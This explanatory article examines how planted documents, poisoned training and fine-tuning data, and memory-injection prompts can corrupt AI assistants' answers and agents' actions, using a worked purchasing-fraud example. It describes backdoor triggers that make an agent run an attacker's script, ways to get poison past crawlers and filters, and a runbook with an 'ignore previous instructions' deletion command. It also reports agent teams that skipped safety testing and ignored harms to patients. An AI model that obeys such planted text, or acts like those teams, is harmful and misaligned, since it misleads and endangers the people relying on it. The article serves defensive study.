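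But companies often connect an assistant to much more than one controlled list, because staff find it more useful that way. At the pump maker, 400 employees might be able to edit the internal wiki. Suppose each of them has a one-in-a-thousand chance, over a year, of having their password stolen or turning against the company. If those risks are independent, the chance that at least one account is in the wrong hands during the year is

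1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 33%.

The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and most people who steal a password won't use it to plant a document. The calculation shows only that a small risk per person can add up to a large one when everybody can edit.

A ticket queue is more exposed, because companies give customers access so that they can write to it. If the assistant searches old support tickets, a stranger can add text by reporting a fault. The purchasing team's shared folder is just as exposed if it takes in suppliers' attachments automatically. In both cases the fraudster doesn't have to break into anything. Xu and colleagues count 42 papers whose main attack plants material in the store, compared with 4 whose main defence works at that stage.

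Access rights partly limit this risk. If an assistant searches only the files its user may open, a planted document can change a buyer's answer only if the buyer has access to it. That excludes a file in an engineer's private folder, but not a page on the company wiki or a letter in purchasing's own folder.

Far more people can plant a document when an assistant searches the open web, because an attacker can publish a web page without any access to the company. Zou and colleagues mention Bing, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity as systems that retrieve outside text, and Copilot can also search the web if a company allows it. They also cite a cautious estimate that attackers could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

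Experiments that add documents directly to a store don't test whether a web page would rank high enough in a search engine to be retrieved. Ranking that high is probably hard for a false page about a famous manufacturer, since it competes with thousands of established pages. A small foundry such as Tarn may have only its own website and a few directory entries, so a false page about it would have much less competition.

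## How does poisoned training data change what a model recommends or does?

The pump maker can delete a forged letter it finds in its shared folder and update the search index, but it can't delete false information that a model learned in training. That information can influence an answer even if every document in the knowledge base is correct.

After each prediction in pretraining, the training software adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the actual next token more likely, even if the text is false. Training on a web page that praises Tarn's housings therefore makes the model slightly more likely to produce similar praise, whether a satisfied customer or a fraudster wrote the page.

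Poisoned text can leave a backdoor, which is a behaviour hidden in the model until a certain piece of text, the trigger, sets it off. For example, an assistant might assess foundries properly until a request contains a particular project code, and then recommend the foundry Tarn regardless of the audit results. Poisoned text can also bias every answer the model gives on a subject, without any trigger. The assistant might then rate Tarn a little above its rivals in every comparison.

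A buyer who tried 50 varied questions about foundries might notice a shifted belief, but would find the backdoor only if one of the questions contained the project code. A shifted belief and a backdoor are harder to tell apart when the trigger is an ordinary word, such as Tarn's name, because every question that names Tarn then activates the backdoor.

### How many documents a backdoor needs

Researchers used to describe the amount of poison as a share of the training data. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) tested four kinds of attack, including planted beliefs, on models with up to 7 billion parameters. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the effects of three attacks measurably survived later training. In a training set of 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens. Larger models usually train on more text, so they would be harder to poison if an attacker needed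 to poison a fixed share of it.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the share of poisoned training data matters. They pretrained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the data. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes. They trained three models for each of the 24 set-ups, 72 in all.

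Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger word and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish whenever it read the trigger. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which shows how unpredictable a text is. If a model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n).

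A perplexity of 50 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. In this experiment, a rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack didn't work reliably on any model. The largest models had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made little difference to whether the attack worked.

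The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of what the 13-billion-parameter models read.

Gibberish is unlikely to cause a bad purchase, because a buyer wouldn't approve a foundry based on random characters. Souly and colleagues also trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language switch. Anthropic, which took part in the research, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The researchers also didn't test whether these backdoors survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

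### An agent that issues an attacker's command

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more dangerous backdoor and put their models through the later training as well. Their agents carry out requests by typing commands into a computer. The backdoor made an agent type a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's website. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so the same backdoor could copy files one week and change supplier records the next.

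The researchers pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then trained the models on clean data in three stages, using first examples of good answers, then pairs of answers with the better one marked (preference training), and finally automatically scored computer tasks.

One trigger was a string of ten unusual characters, which an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could easily appear in a routine request from someone at that company. The pump maker's equivalent would be a folder with the company's name in its path, so staff would set off the backdoor themselves by asking for ordinary work on their own files.

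The table gives the percentage of prompts that led to the attacker's command after all the later training, averaged over three runs. The researchers tried each prompt 32 times.

| Parameters | File path, per try | File path, at least once in 32 tries | Unusual characters, per try | Unusual characters, at least once in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7 | 13.1 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9 | 51.9 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
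| 4 billion | 50.9 | 92.7 | 1.8 | 10.5 |

Counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 tries works makes sense for an agent that many people use all day, because an attacker may need only one success. A single request to the largest model set off the backdoor 50.9% of the time. If every prompt had that chance, at least one of 32 tries would succeed almost every time (1 − 0.491³² ≈ 100%). In fact, at least one try succeeded for 92.7% of prompts, so some prompts must have set off the backdoor rarely or never.

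The later training had almost no effect on the file-path backdoor in the largest model. The 32-try figure was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. Ordinary tests didn't reveal the backdoor. The poisoned models of this size averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model, and the poisoned models almost never produced the command without the trigger. The researchers looked for the command in the agent's output, and a second model judged that 98.5% of the commands triggered by the file path would have worked.

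The effect depended heavily on how the poison was written. The figures in the table are for poison written as ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change, that stated as fact that certain paths call for the command. When the poison instead consisted of sample conversations in which an assistant gave the command, the 92.7% fell to 3.2%. Prose is also harder for a developer to filter out because it looks like the rest of the web.

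A dose of 0.1% is still a lot of text. Here it was 100 million tokens, or about 500,000 short documents. Hu and colleagues therefore tried smaller doses on the largest model, in single runs with the unusual characters as the trigger. The smallest dose was

0.0005% × 100 billion tokens = 500,000 tokens,

which is close to the 420,000 tokens that produced gibberish in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. But the agent gave the command on only 1.4% of prompts in at least one of 32 tries, down from 20.0% in a matching run at the full dose.

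The command may be harder to teach than gibberish, or the later training may have weakened it. The poison also came as 2,500 short documents instead of 250 long ones. The experiments differ in too many ways to say which of these mattered. The researchers didn't try the smaller doses with the file path, the more effective trigger and the one a company has more reason to worry about.

### Getting poison into the training data

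In both experiments, the researchers put the poison directly into the training data. A real attacker has to get it onto web pages that a developer collects, and then past the developer's filters. Anthropic argues that this difficulty has always limited attackers more than the number of documents they need. An attacker who could guarantee that one page would be included could make that page longer.

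Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chances for one route, the comment sections of ordinary websites. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use for pretraining, and found comments on 3.4%. To avoid harming real sites, they put poisoned comments into their own copies of the pages. Software that extracts the text of a page kept 71.9% of the comments. Of those, 5.5% survived the filters of Dolma 3, an openly published set of training data. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data is therefore

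0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%,

and getting 250 poisoned documents through would take about

250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 attempts.

The researchers say automated software could make that many attempts. The attacker could also skip pages that have no comment section, and would then need to post only 250 / (0.719 × 0.055), or about 6,300, comments. However, in a larger sample, only about 23% of the pages with comments let people post without an account, and the estimate leaves out hidden defences against bots.

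A more serious problem is that the figure of 250 comes from the gibberish experiment, where the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. These comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them would contain about 9,400 words, a small fraction of the 420,000 tokens in that experiment. An attacker might therefore need far more than 250 comments.

Some developers also use a model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tested this, random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, but claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting would therefore stop most gibberish attacks but let through most claims that could influence a buyer. Online advertisements were a poor way to plant such text because their text doesn't reach the archive.

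### Why a planted brand preference faded

Graf and colleagues also tested whether such claims change a model's preferences. They wrote questions and answers that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair of brands, they mixed 40 examples into the pretraining data and kept 20 for testing. They measured how often the model gave a test answer a higher probability than the same answer with the brand names swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50%.

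After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned the models on clean examples of chat and safe behaviour. The table shows how many percentage points higher the poisoned models scored than clean models of the same size when 0.1% of the pretraining tokens were poisoned.

| Parameters | After pretraining | After clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 |
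| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 |

In the largest model, clean fine-tuning cut the planted preference from 19.0 points to 2.6. The remaining 2.6 points could be chance, because there were only 20 test questions for each pair of brands. A much smaller dose of 0.001%, or about 520,000 tokens for this model, produced a shift of 11.2 points before fine-tuning and 2.3 after.

Later training removed most of a brand preference but left the agent's backdoor almost intact. The trigger probably explains part of the difference. Clean training examples don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change the model's response to it. A brand preference affects ordinary answers, which later training is meant to change.

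How the poison is written may matter just as much. The brand examples were questions and answers, and the models must have trained on the same 40 many times. The agent's backdoor came from hundreds of thousands of varied documents, and it nearly disappeared when the researchers used sample conversations instead. If thousands of different articles favored Tarn, the resulting preference might therefore last longer than the one for Citroën did. Neither group tested this, so the pump maker shouldn't assume that a developer's fine-tuning will remove a planted preference.

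Later training can also create preferences that nobody planted. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models about 42 product categories. The models most often named Nike when asked for a running shoe brand, but most often recommended Brooks when asked for a recommendation. Their final recommendation differed from the brand they named in 26 of the 42 categories.

Parikh then examined three open models whose developers had published a copy after each stage of training. Preference training raised the probability of choosing the recommended brand over the well-known one by 11 to 24 percentage points, yet the training data hardly mentioned these brands. Parikh searched one model's 260,000 pairs of answers for requests for advice in the 26 categories and found only three in which the answer judged better named the recommended brand first. Parikh suspects that the preference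 comes from the models that judged the answers.

These were short questions about well-known consumer brands, and models may behave differently with small foundries. Even so, the result makes poisoning harder to recognise. If the pump maker's assistant kept favouring Tarn, the cause could be poisoned data, ordinary training or Tarn's good record, and the recommendations alone wouldn't show which.

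### False medical facts

Training data that teaches a model a false fact can do more damage than data that gives it a mild preference. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced part of the Pile, a public collection of training text, with medical falsehoods. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens made models trained on the text more likely to repeat medical errors, but the poisoned models still did as well as clean ones on the standard tests for medical models.

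According to TechSpot, the researchers chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medication, and had GPT-3.5 write falsehoods about them. In the first experiments, which used larger shares of poisoned data, the models also gave more harmful answers on medical subjects that the researchers hadn't targeted. When 0.001% of the training data was poisoned, more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information. TechSpot doesn't give the error rate for a model trained on clean data, so it's unclear how many of these errors the poisoning caused.

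The brand preference faded with later training, but TechSpot reports that neither fine-tuning on instructions nor changing the prompt fixed the false medical claims. This is another reason not to rely on later training to clean up a model.

The researchers estimated that a similar attack on a model with 70 billion parameters would take 40,000 articles, which would cost less than $100 to generate. That estimate excludes the work of getting the articles into the training data. If the attacker used comments and had the same 0.13% chance with each attempt, 40,000 successes would take about 30 million attempts. NYU Langone, the hospital where some of the researchers work, describes another method, which is to hide a fake article in the invisible code of a web page, where a program that collects training text might still pick it up.

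Alber and colleagues also built a check on the model's answers. It uses a knowledge graph, a store of verified facts recorded as links between terms, such as a drug and the disease it treats. Software finds the medical terms in an answer and looks up whether the graph supports the connection between them. The check caught 91.9% of harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines that figure with the share of alarms that were correct, was 85.7%. From these,

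share of alarms that were correct = (0.857 × 0.919) / (2 × 0.919 − 0.857) ≈ 80%,

so about a fifth of the alarms were false.

This check can catch a false answer even if nobody knows where the falsehood came from. But it only works where someone has already collected the correct facts. A similar check could verify Tarn's account number, but not a claim that Tarn is the best foundry for a new pump.

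### Would it work on the largest models?

Researchers can't easily repeat these experiments on the models that companies use, because pretraining one costs too much. The best commercial models are far larger than the models tested, which had at most 13 billion parameters in the gibberish experiment, 4 billion among the poisoned agents and 1.3 billion in the brand experiment.

The effect of model size also differed between attacks. The gibberish attack needed about the same number of documents at every model size. The agent's backdoor became stronger as models grew, while the brand preference faded more in larger models after fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues expect their attack to be at least as serious at commercial scale but say they couldn't confirm it. Many developers now add a stage of training on high-quality text between pretraining and fine-tuning, and nobody knows whether poison would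 survive that stage in the same way.

How hard it is to poison a model depends largely on whether an attacker needs a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the training data. One determined person could plant a few hundred or a few thousand documents. But for a model trained on 11 trillion tokens, 0.1% would be 11 billion tokens, which would be very hard to plant unnoticed. There is good evidence that a fixed number is enough for simple behaviours such as producing gibberish, but the evidence is still limited for agents that issue harmful commands.

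### Fine-tuning on the company's own data

The pump maker can control its own fine-tuning data, unlike the data a developer collects from the web. Suppose it fine-tunes the assistant on its three thousand past purchasing decisions. An employee who wanted to help a bad foundry could add invented decisions approving suppliers whose quotations contain the phrase "harbour delivery". Outsiders may also have access. Souly and colleagues point out that companies often get fine-tuning data from contractors, and an attacker could be working for one.

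In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share of the data. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on whether the attack worked. *SilentCall* (2026) reports the same pattern in 161 fine-tuning runs on an agent with 4 billion parameters. No backdoor worked reliably with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common at about 1,000.

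Other backdoors need far fewer poisoned examples. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an attack that poisoned 2% of 4,500 examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. With those 90 examples, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time when the trigger was present. At the pump maker, 90 decisions would be 3% of the total and 750 would be a quarter. A purchasing manager would probably notice 750 invented approvals but could easily miss 90.

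In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to teach a model a backdoor on its own, but teach it reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The clean examples help the model learn which feature matters. Suppose the invented decisions all contain the phrase "harbour delivery" and approve foundries that failed their audits. From these alone, the model might learn to approve every foundry, which a buyer would soon notice. The genuine decisions reject foundries that failed, so the clearest difference between the two sets is the phrase. The model can then learn to approve a failed foundry only when that phrase appears.

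Someone who reads the decisions one at a time may therefore miss the problem. Each invented approval could look like a manager's reasonable exception, and the pattern would appear only when someone compared many of them.

Poisoned fine-tuning data can also shift a model's beliefs. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) describes how a small amount of poisoned data gave OpenAI's models a political bias, despite the company's checks on customers' fine-tuning data. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) cites an experiment in which poisoning 0.1% of the training data raised the share of negative responses from 0% to 40%. A rival of Tarn could try to get a similar result by adding complaints about Tarn to the past decisions.

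Researchers disagree about how easily a company could undo the damage. *Be Kind, Rewrite* warns that no known method effectively removes a backdoor learned in fine-tuning. But in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, clean preference training switched off the backdoor. Both the training and the backdoor concerned harmful requests. Hu and colleagues used preference data from the same collection, but it had no effect on a backdoor involving computer commands. Clean training may work best when it covers the behaviour that the attacker changed, but a company that hasn't found the backdoor won't know which behaviour that is.

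A company that pays someone else to fine-tune its model gives up some control. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes how an employee of the provider could add poisoned examples before training and delete them afterwards. The pump maker could then inspect the stored data, find only its own three thousand decisions and still receive a model with a backdoor. A checksum of the stored data would also match.

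The pump maker may not need to fine-tune. The assistant can get the purchasing policy and supplier records from the knowledge base, where errors are easier to correct, and written instructions can specify the format it should use.

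## When does a wrong answer become a wrong decision?

A wrong answer from the pump maker's assistant does no harm until somebody acts on it. Before the company pays the wrong account, bad data have to reach the model's context, the model has to follow them, and everyone who could catch the error has to miss it. Call the chances of these steps the reach rate, the follow rate and the miss rate. Over a month,

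wrong decisions = questions × reach rate × follow rate × miss rate.

Suppose staff ask the assistant 10,000 questions a month. Bad data reach the context for 0.5% of them, the model follows the bad data 40% of the time, and people miss 70% of the resulting errors. These numbers are invented. They give

10,000 × 0.005 × 0.40 × 0.70 = 14 wrong decisions a month.

In other words, 50 questions bring up bad data, 20 of those get a wrong answer, and staff catch 6 of the 20.

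The same formula works for incomplete data if the reach rate is the chance that the deciding fact is missing from the context, and the follow rate is the chance that the model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining. For poisoned training data, the reach rate is the chance that a question contains the trigger or involves the poisoned subject.

Because the rates multiply, halving any one of them halves the number of wrong decisions. A company that rents its model may be unable to change the follow rate much, but if its staff missed 35% of errors instead of 70%, the 14 wrong decisions would fall to 7. The formula doesn't account for what each wrong decision costs, so a misquoted delivery date counts the same as a lost deposit.

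### Why the average misleads

The result is correct only if the company measures each rate on the cases that passed the previous step. A follow rate from a public benchmark and a miss rate from a staff exercise may come from very different questions. The errors that models follow most readily can also be the ones people are least able to catch.

Suppose half of the 50 affected questions are about general engineering. The model follows bad data on 10% of these, and staff miss 50% of the errors. The other half are about private facts such as account numbers, for which the rates are 70% and 90%. The averages are still 40% and 70%, but the number of wrong decisions is now

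25 × 0.10 × 0.50 + 25 × 0.70 × 0.90 = 17,

and nearly 16 of the 17 are about private facts.

The average is even less useful when someone is attacking the company. The errors in an old supplier list affect cheap and expensive decisions alike, because nobody aimed them. A fraudster picks the question for which a wrong answer is worth most, such as where to send a large deposit, and writes a letter to match it. The reach rate for that question is then close to 100%, and with the other rates unchanged the chance of a wrong payment is

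1 × 0.40 × 0.70 = 28%.

That is 200 times the 0.14% average for all questions. The follow rate would probably be higher too, since no model has learned Tarn's account number from training. If it were 90%, the chance of a wrong payment would be 63%.

Suppose the 14 accidental errors cost an average of $500 each, or $7,000 a month, and Tarn's deposit is $300,000. The expected loss from the one forged letter is 0.28 × $300,000 = $84,000. A manager who tracked only the number of errors would see it rise from 14 to 15 at most.

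The fraudster can also try more than once. If he or she forges letters about five suppliers, and each letter independently has a 28% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.72⁵, or about 81%. The attempts may not be independent, because a buyer who spots one forgery will probably warn finance about others.

### How often professionals follow wrong advice

Several recent experiments help estimate the miss rate. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food assistance. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A randomly chosen control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question. The researchers controlled how many of the suggestions were wrong. The table shows the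 percentage of right answers on the 35 questions for which at least some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion.

| Questions | Wrong suggestion | No suggestion | Right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 18.5 | 38.0 | 72.9 |
| Easy (4) | 29.7 | 75.0 | 85.4 |
| Medium (11) | 22.2 | 53.9 | 79.1 |
| Hard (20) | 13.2 | 22.4 | 67.7 |

Wrong suggestions cut the share of right answers by about half overall and by 60% on the easy questions, although the 60% figure is based on only four questions. With a wrong suggestion, 81.5% of answers were wrong. This is the closest figure to a miss rate, because someone who doesn't know the right answer can't catch the error.

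The caseworkers couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, close to zero. They reported following about 70% of its suggestions, and their agreement didn't differ significantly with its quality. But a careful buyer who can phone Tarn should do better, because the researchers had asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, and 37% failed an attention check.

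Training in AI didn't protect a group of doctors from errors in a model's recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5% in the other group. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, accuracy on those cases fell by about 29 percentage points.

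People also accept wrong answers from colleagues, so AI may not be the whole cause. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a wrong grade of 5 out of 10. Some were told that a colleague had given the grade, and others that an AI system had. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so the teachers could find the fair grade by counting.

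When the fair grade was 8, the teachers' own grades were off by an average of 1.39 points with the colleague's label and 1.59 with the AI label. In a regression, the increase was 22%. When the fair grade was 2, the label made no significant difference. The teachers who deferred most to the AI were younger, highly educated and confident with technology, and a company might well choose similar people to try out a new assistant. If buyers behave as the teachers did, they may examine an unfairly harsh verdict on Tarn less closely when it comes from an AI than from a colleague, which would help a rival who had planted complaints.

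### Citations can make a wrong answer more convincing

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied a RAG assistant that cites its sources. 46 dermatology physicians made 736 decisions. They answered each question alone, then saw the assistant's answer with its citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and gave a final answer.

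The assistant raised overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 of the decisions the physician had been right and the assistant was wrong, and the physicians gave up their right answer in 17 of these. They did so in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one citation supported the assistant's wrong answer, but in only 2 of the 25 where no citation seemed to support it. The researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random, so the questions with convincing citations may also have been harder.

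When a wrong answer cites a forged letter or an old supplier list, the cited document does support it, so the pump maker should expect a result closer to 15 in 23 than to 2 in 25.

Pathologists did much better in two other experiments. In the randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 of those met the trial's strict definition of harm, which required the pathologist to adopt the AI's error. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include assessments where the advice was right, so the rate for wrong advice must have been higher. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

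One likely reason for the difference is that pathologists can compare the advice with the tissue sample in front of them. A buyer who sees a wrong account number can check it only by opening finance's list or calling Tarn.

### What made people more careful

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a 2026 trial in which Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested a warning system. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 and put deliberate errors in three of the recommendations. The design partly repeated that of the 2025 trial, but this time one group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating from three other models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning. The researchers tested the two cues together, so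 the result doesn't show which one helped.

The traffic light can work for medical cases because other models have learned medicine in training. It would be little help in checking Tarn's account number, because three other models that read the same forged letter would probably all give the number a green light.

Changing how the assistant presents its advice may help more. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested AI support for people who report illegal online content and have to choose the law that applies. One version gave conventional explanations. The other was "evaluative", a style that generally helps people weigh the evidence for different options instead of defending a single recommendation. When the AI was wrong, the share of people who chose the right law was 28 percentage points higher with the evaluative version. For a supplier decision, the pump maker's assistant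 could similarly list the evidence for and against Tarn. This would be less useful for an account number, because there are no arguments to weigh.

The evidence is mixed on whether experience protects people from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Wrong suggestions cut correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation with only 20 residents, also found that more radiology training gave strong protection. Among Gosciak's caseworkers, however, years of experience were only weakly related to accuracy.

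Telling staff to distrust the assistant would also cause errors. Even when every suggestion was right, Gosciak's caseworkers answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly, because they often rejected good advice. In Chanda's experiment, physicians who saw the assistant's advice corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. If they had ignored the advice, they would have ended up with 87 more wrong answers.

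### A corrupted runbook

An engineer repairing a computer system may have much less time to check advice than a buyer. In *TriFleetRCA*, Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) built an assistant that finds the cause of faults at remote sites by reading system logs and runbooks (written instructions for dealing with faults). They were concerned that an attacker could edit a runbook on a company wiki so that the assistant would recommend a destructive command as the repair. An engineer called out at three in the morning might then run the command.

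The researchers tested the assistant on a small group of servers after deliberately causing four kinds of fault. They also planted a runbook containing a command to ignore previous instructions and delete the namespace, the part of the system that contained the application. In 80 analyses, a guard searched the runbooks for wording typical of such attacks and rejected the planted one every time. In another 20, the researchers switched off the guard, and the planted runbook reached the model. The model, Qwen2.5-14B, never recommended deleting the namespace.

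The guard therefore reduced the reach rate to zero, but it prevented no harm, because the follow rate without it was also zero. No engineers took part, so the experiment doesn't provide a miss rate.

Twenty analyses are too few to show that the model is safe. If the model followed poisoned runbooks 14% of the time, 20 independent trials would still have about a 5% chance of showing no failures (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). These trials weren't fully independent, since they repeated the same four faults. The attack was also crude. Patel and colleagues note that a subtler runbook, stating that standard practice is to recreate the namespace, would get past the guard, but they didn't test whether the model would follow it.

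Incomplete data caused a clearer failure. An early version of the assistant often didn't collect the record of why a program had stopped. When the system shut down a program for using too much memory, the model reported only that the program kept crashing, with a confidence of 0.8. An engineer who double-checked only low-confidence answers would have accepted this one.

Checking the citations wouldn't always have helped. When a network rule blocked all outgoing traffic, the model cited the wrong evidence in all 25 analyses, even though it often named the right cause. An engineer who followed those citations would have looked at the symptoms instead of the rule.

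*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) found that over-reliance on language models is a central concern among staff who monitor company networks for attacks.

### When an agent acts on the answer

If the pump maker lets an agent pay deposits, no buyer reads the account number first. With no other checks, the miss rate in the invented example rises from 70% to 100%, and wrong decisions rise from 14 to 20. The increase is fairly small because people were already missing most of the errors.

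Software can check better than a person when the company has a list of correct details that the fraudster can't change. A program can compare every account number with finance's list, even late on a Friday, when a buyer might skip the check.

An agent may also read far more data than a person asking one question. Suppose each search has a 0.5% chance of bringing up bad data and the agent makes 20 searches to complete a purchase. If the searches are independent, the chance that at least one brings up bad data is

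1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

The agent can also later treat its own errors as evidence, as with the saved supplier profile. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) warns that an agent's wrong judgement in a business process may become part of a chain of execution, evaluation and re-planning. For example, after paying the fraudster, the agent might enter the new account number in Tarn's record. Its check before the next payment would then find a match.

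An agent's speed also leaves less time to catch a wrong answer. It can send a deposit within seconds, whereas a buyer might take a day to approve it, and during that day a colleague could mention having spoken to Tarn about its bank account.

The damage an agent can do depends on what the company allows it to do. Patel and colleagues' assistant could only give advice. If it had been able to run commands and had followed the planted runbook, it could have deleted the application before the engineer read the diagnosis.

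### Agents in teams check less

Companies can also divide a task among several agents. At the pump maker, one agent might read supplier documents, another compare quotations and a third prepare the payment. More agents could catch more errors if they check independently. If two agents independently checked the account number and each missed 70% of errors, both would miss only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. But if both relied on the same forged letter, the second check would add almost nothing.

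Agents may also check less when they work in a team. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager agent and eight programmer agents. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Meeting both goals was impossible, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up for lower costs.

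With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases the software caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team of agents wrote it than when one agent did. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

To find out why, the researchers had another model read the agents' records and note whether any agent had tested the finished software on real data, discovered harm to patients and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. Each programmer tended to stay within its own part of the job, and some agents that noticed a problem ignored it or left it to others. Across the models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams. After the researchers accounted for these three steps, the difference fell to about 4 points and was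 no longer statistically significant.

Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable arrangement combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one agent responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it. This brought the teams back to the level of single agents. The pump maker could similarly make one agent responsible for checking the whole purchase, including where the account number came from.

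The gap varied greatly between tasks. When the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, it was only 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the other models, and missing checks explained less of the gap. All five models were from Anthropic, and the researchers didn't plant any bad data. The experiment is therefore a reason to expect higher miss rates in teams, but it doesn't measure how often a team would miss a forged account number.

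### Preferences planted in memory

A forged letter affects only the questions it matches, but text planted in an assistant's memory can affect many more.

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were promoting themselves through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their web pages. Some had sent similar links by email. Clicking one opens the reader's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

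Microsoft examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies were real businesses, not criminal groups, and worked in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and law. One sold security products. Some prompts tried to store whole passages of advertising in the assistant's memory. Companies can make the buttons with free software, so they don't need any special skill to add one.

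Data can be poisoned for the purpose of advertising. In an example invented by Microsoft, a finance chief clicks a summary button on a blog post, and clicking it sends the finance chief's AI assistant a statement that a particular cloud computing supplier is the best. Several weeks later, the finance chief has forgotten the click and asks the assistant to compare suppliers. The assistant strongly recommends that supplier, and the company signs a contract worth millions.

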